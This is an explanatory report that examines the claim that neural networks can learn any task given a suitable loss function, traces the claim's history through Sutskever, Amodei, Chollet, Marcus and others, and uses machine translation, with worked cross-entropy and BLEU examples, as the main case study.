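# The belief that any task can be learned with the right loss function, and its use in arguments for unbounded AI power

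## Tasks, loss functions and the argument in four premises

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from examples or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. The dominant method today is to train very large neural networks. Because this method has worked on problems as different as translation, the game of Go and protein folding, many researchers have concluded that a large enough network can learn any task, given enough data and a suitable loss function, which is a formula that scores how bad the network's output is. This belief has no settled name, so this report calls it "the learnability claim".

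Some writers go further and argue that if machines can learn any task, they can become generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent machine could keep improving itself until nothing limited what it could bring about. That conclusion is far removed from a formula for scoring errors, and whether the reasoning is sound depends a good deal on what words like "task", "learn" and "suitable" mean in it.

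### How a network learns a task

A task is a kind of input or situation together with a standard for what counts as a good response. Sorting spam from other email is a task, and so is running a hospital, though the standard for a hospital is far harder to write down. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs and contains adjustable numbers called parameters. The line y = ax + b is one of the smallest models. If x is the day's temperature and y is ice cream sales, each choice of the parameters a and b gives a different forecast.

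Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a 2021 introduction for general readers, starts with this line and builds up to a neural network, which has the same ingredients but many more of them. The network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common one turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone), and uses the results as inputs for another round. Cotra's smallest network has ten parameters, while the largest in regular use when she wrote had hundreds of billions.

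Training a model means searching for parameter values that make it do the task well. Cotra illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A programmer who plays badly could still list every possible strategy, have them all play one another, and keep the one that wins most often. A model with a billion parameters has too many possible settings to list, so deep learning relies on gradient descent. The program starts from random values, runs the model on a few examples from the training data, and computes the loss. It then uses calculus to work out how much slightly increasing each parameter on its own would raise or lower the loss. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next few examples. In the learnability claim, "learning" means only this process. Cotra mostly avoids the word because she thinks the process is more like natural selection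 than like a person learning.

A low loss on the training data is useful only if the model also does well on new cases, which is called generalisation. A spam filter that had memorised ten million old emails would score perfectly on them and might be useless on tomorrow's. Zhang and Shum (2022), in *Statistical Foundation Behind Machine Learning and Its Impact on Computer Vision*, explain the problem by separating two quantities. The empirical loss is the average loss over the examples that the engineers have collected. The expected loss is the average over every case that could turn up, weighted by how likely each is. Gradient descent works on the empirical loss, while the user cares about the expected loss, and the two can differ widely. For the toy problem of spotting faces in pictures of 20 by 20 pixels with 16 shades of grey, Zhang and Shum count about 4.5 × 10^481 possible pictures,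 nearly all of which will be missing from any training set.

The hope that a model will generalise usually rests on the assumption that the cases in use follow the same distribution as the cases in training, meaning that each kind of case occurs as often in one as in the other. When they don't, the model can make strange errors. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, gave Google Translate a German sentence about ordering someone named Mehl to run. *Mehl* is also the German word for flour, and the training sentences had repeatedly used it that way, so the English translation had the order given to flour. Translation systems have improved much since then, but a claim that a model does a task "well on new cases" still needs to specify which new cases.

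### One word of a translation

The commonest loss function in translation is cross-entropy, and its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, take the English sentence "The green witch arrived" and its Spanish counterpart "Llegó la bruja verde", word for word "arrived the witch green". A translation system learns from a great many such pairs; one collection from the United Nations has around ten million sentences. For each pair, the model takes in the English and assigns a probability to every word that could come first in the Spanish, then to every word that could come second, and so on. (Real systems work with pieces of words, which changes nothing here.)

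The loss for one word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word in the recorded translation. If the model gives *Llegó* a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model gives *Llegó* a probability of 0.6, which lowers the loss to −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The loss would be zero at a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

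The extra probability on *Llegó* has to come from the other words. Suppose the model had at first put 0.7 on *La*, which begins "La bruja verde llegó", a Spanish sentence that reports the same event in a different order. If the other words keep the same proportions to one another, *La* drops from 0.7 to 0.35 as *Llegó* rises. The loss falls by more than two thirds, even though the translation that was most likely at first was already a good one.

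If the model gives *verde* (green) a probability of 0.2 and *roja* (red) 0.7 for the last word of the sentence, the loss is again 1.61, even though the model now leans towards a witch of the wrong colour rather than a harmless change of word order. Cross-entropy scores the match with one recorded translation and doesn't measure whether the meaning came across.

Specialists know that a sentence can have several good translations. Li and Lu (2021), in *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the usual training treats translation as a one-to-one mapping. They propose a modified loss that allows for several good translations, and it outperformed the standard loss on the datasets they tried. Students still learn the simpler practice first. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026), for example, describe training a system "against one translation".

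A fair defence of the standard loss is that no model trains on only one sentence. Different translators make different choices, and over a large collection the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of those choices. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the same formula both as pulling the model towards the single recorded sentence and as estimating the real distribution of translations. If 60 per cent of translators would open with *Llegó* and 40 per cent with *La*, the best possible model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its average loss on the first word is 0.67. This remaining loss is irreducible error, which neither more data nor a larger network will remove, because the information available to the model does not settle the answer.

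Even a model that reached this floor would only match what translators tend to write. That match is a proxy for good translation, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. This proxy is often excellent, but the learnability claim holds only if every task has a proxy that is good enough.

### Predicting text and earning reward

Next-token prediction applies the same loss to ordinary text, so no translator is needed to provide the right answers. A token is a word or a piece of one. Engineers gather an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and train the model to predict each token from those before it. The right answer is always the token that comes next in the text. Jurafsky and Martin show how many tasks fit into this form. Continuing "The square root of 4 is" correctly requires arithmetic, and continuing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about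 literature. To find out whether a film review is favourable, one can give it to the model and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A single loss function thus seems to cover a vast number of tasks, which helps explain why the learnability claim looks so plausible today. Jurafsky and Martin also caution that this kind of training has no means of ensuring that the text a model produces is true.

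When there is no recorded answer to match, training uses a reward, which is a score for how good an action or outcome is. Training raises the reward by trial and error, whereas gradient descent lowers a loss. A chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. Language model training also uses rewards. After next-token prediction and a further round of training on instructions paired with good responses, engineers collect pairs of candidate replies, people mark the better reply in each pair, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

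How far training can go depends partly on where the score comes from. Cotra observes that a model trained to imitate people ends up approximating them, although it could run faster and in many copies. Training on human approval can go further, since judges often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Training on practical tests, such as whether code runs, a proof is valid or a chip uses less power, might go further still and select strategies that no person would have thought of or even recognised as good. From here on, "a suitable loss" also covers a suitable reward.

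### The argument

The learnability claim is that a large enough model can learn any task, given enough data and a suitable loss function. "Suitable" must mean that someone can compute the loss and that improving it in training produces good performance by the task's own standard. If it meant "whichever loss turns out to produce success", the claim would be true by definition.

"Large enough" and "enough" can also stand for impractical amounts. A theorem guarantees that some neural network can represent almost any function, but not that we can build or train it. As Cotra notes, the network for a hard task might need a computer the size of Saturn, or gradient descent might have next to no chance of finding the right parameters. She doubted both, and in 2021 thought it plausible that training models to outdo people at open-ended work would become affordable within decades. Learning theory has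 stricter definitions of "learnable" that quantify these requirements.

The argument from this claim to unbounded power has four premises, reconstructed here from pieces that appear in many places. No single author states it in this form, and people who accept one piece may well reject another.

1. With a suitable loss, enough data and a large enough network, training produces a model that has learned the task and does it well on new cases.
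2. Every task has a suitable loss.
3. A method that can learn each task yields a generally intelligent system.
4. Such a system can improve itself, and nothing caps what it can achieve.

The learnability claim combines premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 would be false if there were a task with a suitable loss and ample data on which ever larger networks kept doing badly in new cases. The price of oil may be such a task, depending on what counts as doing well. Landgrebe and Smith use it as their example of an erratic process, one in which the inputs bear no consistent relation to the outcome. A forecaster that reaches the irreducible error has done as well as the information allows, and if that counts as doing well, the oil market is not a counterexample. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a bolder candidate, open-ended human dialogue. They granted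 that machine learning had succeeded in translation but argued that dialogue varies without limit, so no collection of it could ever be large enough to train on. This example is much weaker now than in 2019, because people converse with language models every day.

A counterexample to premise 2 would be a task that people can recognise as done well, but for which no computable score would lead training to good performance. *Response to Blake Richards*, an online essay on general AI, is confident about learning but much less so about losses. It says that learning algorithms "can be pointed at almost anything, depending on the loss function". AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learns chess under one reward and would learn suicide chess, which has the opposite goal, under another. But the essay also says that nobody knows which loss would produce a powerful AI that tries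 to bring about human flourishing. This doesn't refute premise 2, since a loss that nobody has found may still exist, but it does mean that the premise needs its own argument.

Premise 3 fails if a method can learn every task separately but never produce a single system that does them all or learns new ones unaided. General intelligence here means the ability to do, or quickly learn, the whole range of tasks that people can. Definitions differ, and the letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in a newsletter, restricts the range to the mental tasks of a typical human. Whichever definition one picks, the existence of a model for each task does not imply that any single model can do them all.

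Blake Richards, the neuroscientist and AI researcher to whom the essay responds, doubts that any one system will fold proteins, manage traffic and chat with people about their grandmother's latest visit. The essay replies that a general system doesn't need all these skills if it can work out how to build things that have them. Others have hoped to reach generality through a single task. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* discusses "AI-complete" problems, which are so hard that solving one would produce an intelligent machine as a by-product, and notes that people have sometimes suggested translation as an example.

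Premise 4 would be false if self-improvement eventually stopped, or if some limit on outcomes held however capable the system became. Another online essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, comes close to linking the two ends of the argument by making continual self-improvement part of the definition of a universal learning machine, but a definition cannot show that the improvement never stops. *Response to Blake Richards* reaches a more modest conclusion, that an AI that people could copy, assemble into teams and run a hundred times faster than a human brain would beat any person at any cognitive task. Such an AI would have superhuman ability, which is different from unbounded power, the ability to bring about outcomes with no ceiling set by the nature of the tasks. Tic-tac-toe shows the difference. An exhaustive search finds a perfect strategy, but that strategy can only draw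 against another perfect player, and more intelligence cannot improve on the draw. Someone can therefore accept premise 1 entirely, expect networks to overtake people at one task after another, and still reject premise 4 without contradiction.

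## Who has held the belief and in what form

Few of the researchers who spread the learnability claim said that a network can learn any task. They usually meant a smaller class of tasks, and they attached conditions that are easy to leave out when repeating the claim. How strongly their statements support premises 1 and 2 depends on those conditions.

### From more data to guaranteed success

An influential early version was about data and did not mention neural networks. In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, published "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". They argued that for language problems, simple models with more data beat elaborate models with less. They recommended tasks such as translation, where people already produce examples in their ordinary work. Their claim compares two approaches, and the better one could still fail at many tasks,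 especially those for which nobody keeps records.

Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, an early report on two talks by Google researchers, traces an older and grander reputation of neural networks to a theorem that a network with a single intermediate layer (one round of weighted sums) can approximate any continuous function. But such a network might need a separate neuron for every possible input, and researchers turned to other methods for a while.

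Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI, did much to revive the old confidence. He ended a 2014 talk on his translation system by concluding that, given a big dataset and a big network, "success is guaranteed". He told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that anyone who trains a very large and deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Success is the only possible outcome*, used his slides in a machine-learning course at the University of Toronto, where they presented success as guaranteed only for those with enough labelled data, enough money for chips and a large enough network.

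Taken literally, the guarantee can't be tested, because whenever training fails, a believer can reply that the network or the dataset wasn't large enough. Sutskever was more careful in a longer piece, the January 2015 guest post *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. He wrote there that training "probably will" solve the problem if the network is large and deep, and he admitted that nobody can predict in advance whether it will solve a given problem. He also gave Beyer a much weaker version, that deep learning may not solve a problem perfectly but will do better than anything else.

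He was also talking about supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for every training example. In the guest post, he wrote that learning without such labels was "completely mysterious" to him. He explained to Beyer that in supervised learning one knows what to minimise, whereas he couldn't say what he wanted from an unsupervised model, which meant he had no suitable loss for it. Next-token prediction later solved much of this problem by taking the right answers from the text itself, so the method's most famous successes came from a kind of learning his guarantee didn't cover.

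### The tenth-of-a-second argument

Sutskever's confidence rested partly on an argument about the speed of the brain. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and people can recognise a face or an object in about 0.1 seconds. A neuron can fire only about ten times in that interval, so recognition must take at most roughly ten consecutive steps, each carried out by huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A layer of an artificial network is also one step of parallel work. Sutskever concluded that a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds.

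He added that the network need not be impossibly large, because the brain isn't. Without this point the argument would be worth little, because a network can in principle do any task by storing the answer to every possible input. Even for the toy face-spotting problem described earlier, it would have to store about 10^481 answers.

The argument's doubtful step is equating a firing neuron with an artificial one. Sutskever conceded in the guest post that this "is not scientific fact", since real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less. A moderate error here would weaken the argument only slightly. If it took five layers to imitate one firing, the network would need fifty layers instead of ten, which is feasible today. The brain can also reuse the same neurons at each step, while a layered network needs a new set for each layer, so a copy might need ten times as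 many, which is still far below 10^481. The argument is a fairly good reason to think that a suitable network exists.

Sutskever told Beyer that this belief motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky on large networks for vision. MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29* credits that work with winning an image-recognition challenge in 2012.

But a network can exist without training ever finding it. Someone who recognises a face in 0.1 seconds has spent years learning to see, with a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years. The argument covers only the steps needed to use the skill, not those needed to acquire it. Sutskever knew this. In the guest post, he treated "powerful" and "trainable" as separate requirements and gave an example of a network that is powerful enough but that he could not train.

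The example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A network that does this for 31 digits is easy to design by hand. It has 31 intermediate neurons. The first switches on if the string contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The network then adds up their outputs with alternating signs, so a string with three ones gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, for odd, and a string with four gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, for even. But when Sutskever tried to train networks on parity, he succeeded with 25 digits and with 29 but never with 31.

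Sutskever's explanation was that gradient descent first picks up the most obvious correlations between input and output, then uses them to find subtler ones. Parity has no obvious correlations, and someone who knows 30 of the 31 digits can still only guess at the answer. The task has a good loss and an unlimited supply of correctly labelled examples, and a small network can compute the answer, so this is the kind of case that could refute premise 1. It doesn't do so by itself, because Sutskever reported only that he had failed and explicitly did not claim that longer strings were impossible. He also thought that the problems people care about do contain easy correlations. That may well be true of most of them, but it is an observation about the world and doesn't follow from anything about neurons.

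An earlier episode shows that failed training does not always mean a task is unlearnable. In a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever recalled that in the early 2000s researchers widely believed nobody could train a ten-layer network. Their mistake was to start from random weights that were too small. If each layer halves a signal's strength, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten layers, and changes in the input barely affect the output. The same simple algorithm worked with larger starting weights, so learning the task took more than data and size. In the same conversation, Sutskever said that no theorem explains why training succeeds and called its success "an empirical fact". Gradient Flow reports a similar admission from him and his Google colleague Jeff Dean.

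Sutskever had a theorem for the step from training data to new cases, which he credits to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A network with N parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take at most 2^(32N) different forms. By the theorem, its error on new cases will be close to its error on the training data once there are more than roughly 32N training cases. For a network with a million parameters, that means about 32 million labelled examples. The theorem assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and it does not establish whether training will reduce the error on that data.

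The argument doesn't cover slow tasks. A mathematician who works on a proof for an hour has time for 360,000 consecutive firings, and nothing about the speed of neurons suggests that ten layers could do the same work. Sutskever limited the argument to perception when he spoke to Beyer, and he named longer chains of computation as an important direction for research. Translating a sentence takes a person much more than 0.1 seconds, but on the podcast he described the move from pictures to sequences of words as "mainly a technicality". He was right that the method would carry over, though his argument gave no reason to expect it. Language models now get their extra steps by writing out intermediate text, since every new token requires another pass through the network.

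### Broader versions

Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, gave business readers a looser rule in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. That limit is ten times as long as Sutskever's. In an essay for Nautilus, the psychologist Gary Marcus cites Ng's suggestion as an expression of the idea that deep learning has no demonstrable limits and might reach general intelligence by itself. This reading is strained, because Ng offered the rule as practical guidance, qualified it with "probably", and applied it only to tasks that take less than a second of thought.

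Ryan Adams gave the version closest to the learnability claim on the 2015 podcast, which he co-hosted. He said that good tools for learning a task are available as long as one can write down an objective function, the general term for a loss or a reward. He came near to asserting premise 1, but he mentioned premise 2 only as a condition and didn't say that one can always write the function down.

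Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of AI at Tesla, applied the idea to programming in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". Instead of writing instructions, the programmer specifies the desired behaviour, usually through a dataset, and an optimiser searches for a network that behaves that way. Karpathy claimed that for a large portion of real-world problems, it is easier to collect the data than to write the program. This is a strong claim about the future of software, but it does not cover every problem. In 2025 he shifted the emphasis to tasks whose results a machine can verify.

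Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This is a historical claim, and it is compatible with some tasks being impossible for any method to learn. Sutton also does not seem to believe that today's language models are the general method he was hoping for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, had the impression that he is sceptical of them. In Patel's tentative paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built exercises to learn to use Excel.

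Patel put that objection to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. Amodei holds one of the strongest versions of the belief. He says he wrote it down in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that Sutton's essay later expressed basically the same idea. According to Amodei, clever techniques matter very little compared with seven things. The first four are computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective function that can "scale to the moon", and the last two keep the calculations numerically stable.

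He doesn't define the lunar metaphor, but it presumably means a score that keeps rewarding improvement however good the model becomes. The score in tic-tac-toe doesn't, because a model soon reaches perfect play and can't score any higher. Predicting text from the whole internet leaves far more room for improvement. Amodei gives next-token prediction and the reward for reaching a goal as examples of such functions. The reward can come from an objective check, as in mathematics and coding, or from human judgement.

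Amodei's main evidence is that language models generalised once they were trained on broad data. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did not do well on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of web pages, and Amodei recalls that when he gave such a model a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen. He expects training by reward to generalise in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to other tasks. On those contests, he says, scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points.

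Amodei puts the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his remaining doubt concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is nearly sure that models will learn these too, because he already sees them carry over what they learn on verifiable tasks. He bases this partly on results inside a company with a large financial interest in the answer. His doubt about such tasks concerns premise 2, and despite his confidence he treats the objective function as something that engineers have to find. He expects AI to spread through the economy very fast but not instantly, and distances himself from the idea that unlimited power would follow almost at once.

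### What the critics predicted

François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a widely used neural-network library, disagreed in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He accepted the claim for perception, where large models trained by gradient descent on enough examples had proved sufficient. For most other tasks, he argued, either no network of practical size can do them, or training can't find one that does, or the right data is missing. He thought most computer programs could not be expressed as a neural network, which is a chain of smooth transformations. He also argued that a network would generalise only to cases close to its training data. To land a rocket on the moon, it would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

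Chollet also made predictions specific enough to check. He wrote that even with millions of product descriptions paired with their source code, nobody could train a model to read a description and produce the code. He considered programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". His prediction about programming has failed. Amodei told Patel that models were writing 90 per cent of the lines of code at Anthropic. The figure is the company's own, and Amodei called it a weak measure because engineers do much besides writing lines of code. It still counts against Chollet's prediction, because he had put programming as a whole beyond the method.

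In his defense, he was writing about the techniques of 2017. Today's coding systems trained on much of the web, not just on pairs of descriptions and programs, and then on rewards for code that works. They also write a program in many small steps, often running it and correcting the errors. A single pass through a network trained on his imagined dataset might have failed. But his explanation was broader than that, and the networks inside today's systems are still chains of smooth transformations trained by gradient descent.

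Chollet and Sutskever may both have been right about sorting. Chollet called it tremendously difficult to learn a sorting algorithm, while Sutskever had found it surprisingly easy to train a small network to sort ten six-bit numbers. A network that can do this has not necessarily learned a procedure that works on a list of any length. The chapter *Future of AI* in a later edition of Chollet's textbook still lists difficulty with novelty among the main limitations of deep learning.

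Marcus's criticism was less absolute. His January 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, lists ten concerns and concludes that other techniques must supplement deep learning if it is to reach general intelligence. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) highlighted his points that deep learning needs huge amounts of data and generalises poorly, and his warning that inflated expectations could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like earlier ones in the field.

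No such winter has come. Amodei says Anthropic's revenue alone grew from about $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The complaint about data has held up better. Amodei himself calls it a genuine puzzle that models train on trillions of tokens while people encounter far fewer words. Whether deep learning needs supplementing is harder to settle, because current systems also run code and search the web, and people disagree about whether such tools are a supplement or something the network has learned to use.

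Marcus went further in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), but language models improved rapidly over the following years, which made the title look wrong. The essay opens with a fair example of overconfidence on the other side. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Reading scans is close to the perceptual tasks for which Sutskever's argument is strongest, but a radiologist's job includes much more.

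### Sutskever's revisions

In December 2024 the NeurIPS conference gave Sutskever's translation paper one of its Test of Time awards, which recognise papers from ten years earlier that have shaped the field (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, 2024). In his acceptance talk he said that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development*, 2024). Pre-training is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and he expected it to end because computing power keeps growing while the internet supplies only a limited amount of text. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he named AI agents, artificially generated data and more computation when a model is used as possible ways forward.

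Sutskever now doubted that datasets could keep growing. This doesn't contradict his 2014 conclusion that anyone with a big enough dataset would succeed, but that conclusion is much less useful in practice if nobody can get such a dataset. He had already seen the difficulty in 2015, when he told Beyer that the "huge open problem" was how to do more with less data.

His remarks of November 2025 challenge premise 1 more directly. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they perform worse on new cases. CTech quotes him as rejecting the belief that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He called for a return to research into how models learn, which his new company, Safe Superintelligence, is also pursuing. The Decoder (2025) reports that, after some readers took him to mean that progress would stop,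 he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

Amodei, speaking a few months later, accepted that models need far more data than people do but guessed that this probably doesn't matter. He argued that a person is born with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers, so its training must also supply some of what evolution gives people. Once trained, it can learn a good deal from the material it is given without further training. Sutskever and Amodei therefore agree that models need much more data than people, but disagree about whether a network that has seen enough of it will then learn new things as readily as a person does.

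## Machine translation as evidence for the belief

Sutskever ended a talk about translation by concluding that "success is guaranteed", and translation has remained a favourite example for the learnability claim. The example is persuasive because experts had argued, with good reasons, that no machine could translate well without knowing what the text was about. How much it supports the claim depends on how well machines translate, which is hard to measure.

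### The box in the pen

In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote that a good translation of a novel takes imagination, creative ability and some knowledge of the author's life and society. Six years later he argued that a computer could not correctly translate one particular sentence of six short words.

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) considered the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who has just found his lost toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two. A reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice, because she knows that a toy box doesn't fit into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

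Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. In his example, "The box was in the pen," readers know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, but the surrounding words don't mention size.

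The first reaction of Bar-Hillel's colleagues was to suggest giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called this a demand for a "universal encyclopedia" and dismissed it as "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite, he wrote, since anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

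Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they occurred sometimes, a person would have to check the machine's work. He also warned against the "80% fallacy" of thinking that a program that does 80% of the job is nearly finished. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the rest, with a few per cent remaining out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

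Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct "pen" takes knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write this knowledge down for the machine. A network trained to predict text from much of the web learns a lot of it, and current language models usually choose the playpen. (The sentence is a poor test of them, though, because textbooks have discussed it for decades and the answer is almost certainly in the training data.) *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached his argument as an appendix, also has a section against the "overestimation of statistics", though machine translation later advanced through statistical methods.

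### Learning from a parliament

For decades most translation programs relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. Around 1990 Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM tried to do without the rules, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both English and French. To translate a French sentence, their program looked for the English sentence with the highest value of P(English) × P(French | English). The first factor is the probability that someone would write the English sentence, and the second is the probability of the French sentence as a translation of it.

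The program had to estimate the second factor without knowing which words corresponded. Two sentence pairs are enough to show the method. Suppose "the house" appears with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first the program treats every pairing within a sentence pair as equally likely, so it credits half of each French word to each English word beside it. Over both pairs, "the" collects a credit of 1 for *la* and ½ each for *maison* and *fleur*, which gives *la* a probability of ½ as its translation and the others ¼ each. "House" collects ½ each for *la* and *maison*, so each has a probability of ½. In the next round, *maison* is twice as probable as a translation of "house" (½) as of "the" (¼), so the program credits two thirds of it to "house". With further rounds, the program approaches the correct dictionary without having been given any rules of French.

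Later statistical systems translated short phrases instead of single words. Google Translate used this method for about a decade.

### How BLEU scores a translation

Researchers needed a quick way to compare such systems, and in 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, a score that measures how much a machine translation overlaps with one or more human translations. BLEU calculates the fractions of the machine's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the human version, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs there. The score is the geometric mean of these four fractions (the fourth root of their product), usually multiplied by 100.

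Suppose the human translation is "The green witch arrived at the small house yesterday", and two systems produce the sentences in this table.

| Machine translation | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red witch arrived at the small house yesterday | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 75.1 |
| Yesterday the green witch arrived at the little house | 8/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 63.1 |

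The sentence with the wrong colour scores twelve points higher than a correct sentence. A final factor lowers the score of translations that are too short. Every word and phrase in "The green witch arrived" matches the reference, but it has only four words to the reference's nine, so BLEU multiplies its score of 100 by e^(1 − 9/4), which gives 28.7.

Researchers add up the matches over thousands of sentences before computing the fractions. Chance matches and mismatches in wording then tend to cancel out when they compare similar systems, and for many years BLEU was good enough for judging whether a change had helped. It is a much weaker measure of how good a translation is in absolute terms, and scores for different languages or test sets aren't comparable.

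### The neural systems

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one network to turn the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second to write the translation from that list. The system scored 34.8 BLEU from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system on the same test. The score came close to the best earlier result, at 36.5, only when the network was instead used to choose among a thousand candidates that the phrase-based system had produced. People were impressed that a general method with few assumptions about language had overtaken a system full of specialised parts.

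The performance also depended on the researchers feeding the network the source sentence backwards. This improved the results markedly because it put the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation, which made training easier.

A much larger improvement came from removing the fixed-length list of numbers, which had to hold long and short sentences alike. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention. Before writing each word, the network computes a weight for every word of the source and takes a weighted average of the words' representations. When it writes *verde*, for example, it can put most of the weight on "green". On the same training data, attention raised their English–French score from 17.8 to 26.8.

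Google switched its public service to a neural system with attention in 2016. Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google reported that it made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system when people compared their translations of isolated simple sentences. A year later Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, also mostly at Google, presented the Transformer, which relies on attention throughout instead of reading the sentence one word at a time. Today's language models descend from it. Landgrebe and Smith give the Transformer's scores as 41.8 from English to French, after training on 36 million sentence pairs, and 28.4 from English to German, after training on 4.5 million.

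The English–French score of neural systems rose from about 35 to about 42 in three years, while the loss function stayed essentially the same. This is good evidence that premise 1 holds for translation, but weaker evidence that only data and size matter, since attention added nine points without extra data.

### The claim of human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time, and Microsoft's best system met this standard against translations the company had ordered from professionals.

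Two groups soon repeated the comparison under stricter conditions. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between machine and human translations, showing them either single sentences or whole documents. For single sentences, the translators judged the machine's version more accurate in 50 per cent of cases and the human's in 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. For whole documents, they judged the human version more accurate in 52 per cent of cases and the machine's in 37 per cent. They also found the human versions more fluent, by 51 per cent to 32 for sentences and 50 to 22 for documents. The human versions did better with whole documents because a system that translates one sentence at a time can call the same organisation by two different names in one article, which nobody reading single sentences will notice.

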